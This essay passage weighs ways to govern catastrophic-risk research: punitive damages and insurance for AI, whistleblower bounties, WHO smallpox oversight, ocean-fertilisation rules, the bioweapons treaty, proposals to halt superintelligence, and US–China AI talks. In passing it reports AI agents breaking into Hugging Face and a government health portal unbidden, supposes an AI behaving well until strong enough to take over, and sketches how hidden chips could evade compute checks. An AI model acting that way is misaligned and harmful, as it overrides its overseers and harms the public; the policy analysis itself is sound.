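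This only works if small accidents are much more likely than the disaster. If the chance of a break-in were 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion, and many companies would be judgment-proof again. If the first accident were the disaster itself, the company would never pay anything. Weil concedes that his scheme can deter large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over would not cause any smaller disasters first.

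A company might also prevent the small accidents without making the disaster much less likely. For example, it could keep its agents away from customers who might sue while using the same agents to train more powerful ones. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how much a company would reduce the uninsurable risk by reducing the harm it can be sued for. This is a good principle, but a court would find it very hard to apply.

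In a case over the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, a court could count the cost of repairing the computers. But to set punitive damages, it would have to estimate how likely the same faults in OpenAI's testing and training were to cause a catastrophe. Experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand, and the damages would vary as much. An award that was much too high could bankrupt a company that had been reasonably careful.

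American law would also have to change. Punitive damages usually require malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The $1 billion award in my example is a hundred times the compensation. Weil calls his proposals much more controversial than his account of existing law, partly because many people doubt they are politically possible.

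In a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil planned to propose combining punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. The insurance would help pay damages. An insurer could also refuse to cover a model it thought too dangerous, which would make it a private gatekeeper if the company could not legally operate without cover. The insurer would probably be fairly cautious, since it would pay for accidents but get no share of the company's profits.

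Other lawyers give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the central problem directly. He may be right about ordinary accidents, because a company facing the full cost has a reason to find precautions that no regulator has thought of. But the case for a regulator is much stronger when the risk is extinction, because a regulator can act without waiting for a near miss.

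### Bounties for reporting forbidden research

A fine on prohibited research has little effect if nobody finds out about the research. One remedy is to pay part of the fine as a bounty to whoever proves the violation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases of financial wrongdoing. A bounty would give everyone who knows about a secret experiment, including the laboratory's technicians, a financial reason to report it. If ten people know and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, there is an 89% chance that at least one will.

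Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes economic penalties for dangerous research, argues that fines could make such research more expensive worldwide without international cooperation. If the research continued, governments could raise the fines. The argument is plausible for a company with offices, customers or bank accounts in a country that imposes the fine, but much less so for a foreign military laboratory, whose government would refuse to pay. Because of the judgment-proof problem, a small group with no money would also have little to fear from a fine.

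Bounties would create new dangers. People might fabricate evidence, break into laboratories' computers, or encourage a colleague to break the rules and then report him. Someone who discovered a violation early might wait for it to become serious if that meant a larger payment. Researchers might stop discussing near misses with anyone who could profit from reporting them, and so lose some of the advice that keeps them safe. Private bounty hunters who pursued scientists across borders could resort to extortion or kidnapping.

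Some of these dangers have fairly simple remedies. A government could pay more for early reports, refuse to pay people who commit crimes to get evidence, and punish false accusations severely. It should also tie the fines to clearly defined acts, such as building a complete mirror genome, because a bounty for reporting "dangerous" research would invite thousands of complaints about ordinary biology.

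### AI liability and insurance in 2025 and 2026

Participants in discussions on AI and cybersecurity named "misaligned incentives and liability structures" as a gap in how society governs AI (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Lawmakers have filled only part of this gap.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. A separate EU directive covers defective products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was negligent. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. That could matter a great deal if AI agents carry out a break-in that nobody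 told them to attempt. Neither law makes a company pay damages for a disaster that it nearly caused.

Insurers have been limiting their cover for AI. In 2025 several large ones, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked US regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One concern is that a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and insurers rely on most customers not claiming in the same year. Some specialists are instead offering cover for AI. Armilla, for instance, sells cover for losses from AI tools that perform badly.

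These exclusions are a weak substitute for a charge. They leave companies to bear more of their own losses, which should make them more careful, but a company without insurance can still release a dangerous model and go bankrupt. An exclusion stops a project only if the law requires insurance.

In November 2026 President Trump's AI task force moved towards less liability. On 12 November it discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. It also encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed, according to Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*. Emergent's *White House Eases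 AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the relief also covers AI companies that report serious incidents. It says the task force recommended limiting liability for 12 months, with a possible extension, and that a month earlier the task force had warned developers of consequences if they failed to report.

It matters a lot which companies get this relief. A hospital that took reasonable precautions and was attacked by an AI agent is a victim, and punishing it may only teach other hospitals to keep quiet. The agent's developer is in a different position because it chose to build and run the agent. The recommendations concern regulators' enforcement, so they would not by themselves stop a victim from suing the developer.

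Some senators have gone further and proposed a law to limit technology companies' liability and states' power to enforce their own rules. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the privacy group EPIC, calls this dangerous while AI is finding software flaws unusually quickly. EPIC is right that companies would have less reason to protect the public. But the task force also has a point, since AI companies have often disclosed break-ins by their agents weeks or months late. American aviation has a narrower compromise, in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the report involves an accident or a crime.

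## International approval and treaties

A court can make a company pay only if the company or its money is in the court's jurisdiction, and national licensing rules don't bind a laboratory abroad. To refuse a project everywhere, governments would have to agree on who decides and accept the decision even when they dislike it. They have come closest to this for smallpox.

### The last smallpox virus

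After vaccination wiped out smallpox in the 1970s, laboratories destroyed their samples or gave them up. Officially, two collections of live virus remain, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk. The World Health Organization (WHO) has overseen research on them since 1999 through the committee described in WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. A proposal goes through these steps:

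1. Scientists who want to use the live virus submit a proposal to WHO, and must do the work at one of the two sites.
2. A scientific subcommittee decides whether to approve it. According to the *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024), the research must benefit public health, and WHO's member states must get access to any vaccines, drugs or tests that result.
3. WHO inspectors check the safety and security of both sites.
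4. The full committee reports each year to the World Health Assembly, where the member states meet.

Larger changes need higher-level approval. In 2004 the committee voted to let scientists insert a gene for a green fluorescent marker into the smallpox virus so that they could test drugs faster. Walgate reports in *Gene manipulation for variola?* that this would be the first permitted genetic engineering of smallpox. Miller adds in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that the committee also wanted to let laboratories around the world work with fragments of up to 20% of the virus's genome, and that WHO still had to approve both proposals.

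Outright refusals are hard to find. According to WHO, all the live-virus proposals the subcommittee approved for 2013 and 2014 extended existing work. PHM, a health campaign network that wants the stocks destroyed, points out that in 2019 the committee said developing safer vaccines required no live virus beyond the studies it had already approved. This nearly ruled out a whole line of research in advance. Scientists may also avoid proposing anything they expect the committee to reject, so a lack of refusals doesn't prove that the committee is lenient.

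Experts have given opposite answers on whether to keep the smallpox virus at all. In 1994 an earlier WHO committee agreed unanimously that the danger of an accident or attack outweighed the value of research, according to Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*. The Assembly planned to have the stocks destroyed but repeatedly postponed their destruction. The present committee advises keeping them, and the Assembly agreed in 2024, with another review due by 2029. The world had changed since the earlier committee's decision, especially after the terrorist attacks of 2001, but the present committee also oversees a research programme that would end if it recommended destruction.

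Neither Russia nor the United States has a clear legal duty to obey the Assembly's resolutions on smallpox, which are recommendations. WHO cannot seize the virus or punish a government that ignores them. Both countries cooperate partly because the arrangement makes their own collections respectable and discourages anyone else from having one. Inspectors also can't find virus that nobody has told them about. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox.

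This system would be hard to copy for other pathogens. Nobody has smallpox, so no hospital needs to handle the virus and nobody can collect it from a patient. Two governments hold all the known samples, and no large industry depends on them. Influenza, by contrast, is in hospitals, farms and wild birds everywhere. DNA synthesis may eventually undermine even the smallpox system, since a laboratory that can make a virus, as the horsepox team did, doesn't need to ask anyone for a sample.

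### Iron in the ocean

Governments have also tried to review ocean fertilisation experiments, which almost anyone with a ship could carry out. Ocean fertilisation means adding iron or other nutrients to seawater so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. It might slow climate change, but it could also damage marine life far from the ship. Controlling it is a similar problem to controlling AI and biotechnology research, though it is not an existential risk.

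In 2008 the members of two treaties on dumping waste at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, decided that nobody should fertilise the ocean except for legitimate scientific research. In 2010 they adopted a framework for deciding which projects qualify. *Marine geoengineering*, a page by the IMO, the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaties, describes the framework.

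A government first asks whether the project is real science. The project should add to knowledge, go through peer review and lead to published results, and nobody should profit directly from the experiment. The government then carries out an environmental assessment, which includes plans to reduce the risk and monitor the effects. The rule on profit suits ocean research because it removes a reason to exaggerate the benefits, but it would exclude nearly every frontier AI project.

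A review of this kind can work when the researchers answer to a government. In January 2009, before the framework was ready, Germany made scientists on a research ship wait while outside institutes reviewed their plan to spread iron in the Southern Ocean, then let them continue. But in 2012 a private company dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off western Canada without a permit, hoping to restore salmon and sell carbon credits.

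The following year the Protocol's members adopted an amendment that would make the rules binding. Governments would have to require permits and would be expected to consider advice from independent international experts. The amendment takes effect 60 days after two thirds of the members accept it, which meant 29 of the 43 members at the time, according to PortNews (2013). Twelve years later it was still not in force, and IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* records another appeal to countries to accept it. Until it takes effect, the London Protocol's 2013 resolution leaves the earlier, non-binding decisions in place.

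The amendment would have gaps even if it came into force. It would cover only listed activities, and ocean fertilisation is the only one listed so far. The United States has not joined the Protocol, and a company could register its ship in another country that hasn't.

The exemption for research also makes more sense for adding iron to the ocean than for laboratory work on viruses. A small patch of iron is fairly harmless, and the main danger comes from adding iron on a huge scale, whereas the first successful experiment with an airborne flu virus may already be dangerous.

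### Duties that every country already has

Even without a special treaty, countries have some duties to their neighbours under customary international law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as binding. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that had damaged farmland in Washington State. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, the International Court of Justice said that a country must assess the environmental effects of an industrial project that may seriously harm another country. The court let each country decide what the assessment should contain.

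The UN's International Law Commission set out fuller rules in 2001. Its draft articles cover activities that carry "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which describes existential risk well. Under the articles, a government should require prior approval for such an activity, have the danger assessed, and notify and consult the countries that might be affected, which would be every country if the project could kill everyone.

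These articles are not a treaty, so they bind countries only where they match existing custom. They also cover only harm with physical causes, such as smoke or an escaped virus. It is less clear whether they cover an AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Stolen records might not count as physical harm, but a power cut at a hospital probably would.

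A more serious limit is that a government only has to take reasonable care. If it reviewed a project honestly but wrongly concluded it was safe, it might have broken no rule. It would also be judging research it wanted for its own economy or army. Kennedy's 1963 memorandum on dangerous experiments had the same weakness.

A worried country also cannot easily get a ruling from the International Court of Justice, which can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its authority. The United States, China and Russia do not accept it in general. In June 1973 the court told France to avoid nuclear tests that would drop fallout on Australia or New Zealand while it considered their complaints. Despite the order, France tested in the atmosphere that summer and again in 1974. It then announced that it would move its tests underground, a decision that protests may have influenced.

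### What the bioweapons treaty leaves out

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 seems a more natural place for a gatekeeper, since nearly every country belongs to it. Its members promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether work is allowed therefore depends on its purpose. Fouchier and Kawaoka made their airborne bird flu to learn about pandemics, so the convention didn't forbid it, however likely the virus was to escape.

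The convention also has no body to check that members comply. Negotiations on binding checks began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) argues that the convention has been more successful than its critics admit, because biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. That is probably true of most countries, but the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after joining.

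Members have been negotiating improvements since 2022 and met again in Geneva in August 2026. They decide by consensus, so any country can block a decision, and Iran and Russia have raised objections. On the first day, delegates refused to confirm some passages they had already agreed to in informal talks. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, told them to go home and consider whether they wanted to be serious. Later they had to work out whether an earlier request for information "biannually" had meant twice a year or every two years. (It had meant every two years.)

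Negotiators had agreed on 93.5% of the draft by the end of the session, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because no country has to honour any part unless all of them accept the whole, and the remaining passages include some of the most difficult. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a dispute over exports, in which some countries want easier access to biological materials and others want to keep the right to refuse. The last five days of negotiation were scheduled for 7–11 December.

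A complete agreement would set up a group of experts to advise members on new science. Such a group might have warned governments about mirror life years before the scientists did, but it would not have the power to approve or refuse experiments. According to CBW Events, the only agreement on checking compliance is that another working group should study the subject, starting in 2027. Meyer warned that if next year's review conference only starts a process, members may have to wait until the following conference, in 2032, to put the results into practice.

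### Two plans for stopping superintelligence

AI doesn't have even a treaty like this one, but researchers have proposed some. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Member countries would support one highly secure laboratory, share the benefits of its work, and ban all other advanced AI development. Companies could still make narrow AI, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins.

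MAGIC would end the race to build the most advanced AI, because only one laboratory would be allowed to build it. CERN also has no rival, though it has never needed a ban on other colliders. The proposal deliberately does not cover whether governments would agree to the ban or the detailed rules for enforcing it, so it gives little guidance on how to detect violations or deal with a country that refuses to join.

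The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted something closer to a real treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Nobody, including the coalition's leaders, could continue towards superintelligence until they could do so without risking catastrophe. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe.

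The draft would ban using more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model. Developers could train models with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if they declared the work and accepted monitoring. The upper limit is strict, since even DeepSeek's V3 used about three times as much.

To check this, countries would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into declared data centres, where inspectors could monitor how the chips were used. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Anyone could keep a cluster with up to the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, which would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% of their top speed.

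The draft also forbids some research, including work on algorithms that would let developers build superintelligence with less computing power, and work that would make cheating harder to detect. Inspectors could interview researchers, and the agreement would protect people who reported violations. If a country refused to join and pursued superintelligence anyway, members could respond with measures ranging from trade restrictions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

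### Would anyone keep to such an agreement?

A country could try to cheat by hiding chips. About 160 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, and they would fit in an ordinary building. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take about 16,000 chips and enough electricity for a small town, which an intelligence agency would be much more likely to find. The checks might therefore work quite well against a secret frontier project but badly against a smaller one.

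How long this lasts depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, the 160 hidden chips could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in about four and a half years. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. The research restrictions are the hardest part to enforce, because a mathematician can have an idea without any equipment. A ban on certain ideas would also seriously reduce academic freedom, and officials might use it against research they disliked for other reasons. The best reply is that the ban doesn't have to catch everyone. If most researchers stopped publishing such work and companies stopped paying for it, progress would probably be much slower.

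Both plans would concentrate power. If MAGIC succeeded, a single laboratory would control the most powerful technology in history, and whoever controlled the laboratory could perhaps control everyone else. MAGIC's supporters can answer that the present race might give the same power to one company or country, with less oversight. The Institute's draft carries less of this risk because nobody would have superintelligence, but the United States and China would still have great influence over what computers the rest of the world could use. Other countries would want a say in the inspections and in when the halt ends.

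An agreement is also least able to stop the countries that matter most. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, despite severe sanctions. Members could probably put more pressure on a small country that depended on imported chips. The threat of force is useful mainly against weak countries, because attacking a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war. The United States and China would have to restrain themselves, which would require each to believe that the other was doing the same and that both would lose if an AI escaped control.

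They don't seem to believe this strongly enough. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Rivals have made dangerous technology safer before. In the late 1980s, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspectors into each other's missile bases. But both already had more missiles than they needed, so neither was giving up a chance to win.

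The least ambitious AI talks are struggling too. In November 2026 a UN conference on weapons that choose their own targets ended with a plan to continue talks until 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Meyer, whose country wanted to negotiate binding rules, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

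### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that China's uses "AI" where America's uses "SI". The next round of talks was due by November.

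The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted the US and China to use their dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. This would be modest but valuable, because two countries can't agree on a limit for dangerous capabilities unless they measure them in similar ways.

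Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of talks planned for that month. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it will work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement also covers only military use, so it does not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

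Trump said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He could support matching national rules and still reject an international body, and he would certainly reject anything like MAGIC. Three days before the summit, his government tightened its limits on Chinese access to AI chips. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China threatened countermeasures, though China also promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that September's limited results may already be close to the most the two countries can achieve.

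The incident channel may be the most useful result so far, but it needs a lot of work first. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on which incidents are serious enough to share, and will probably need technical staff to handle them. The United States has no general federal law requiring such reports, only state laws such as California's. A company may also learn of its role in an incident too late for its government to give the other a prompt explanation. OpenAI's report on the attack on Hugging Face dates it to 11–13 July, but the company did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.
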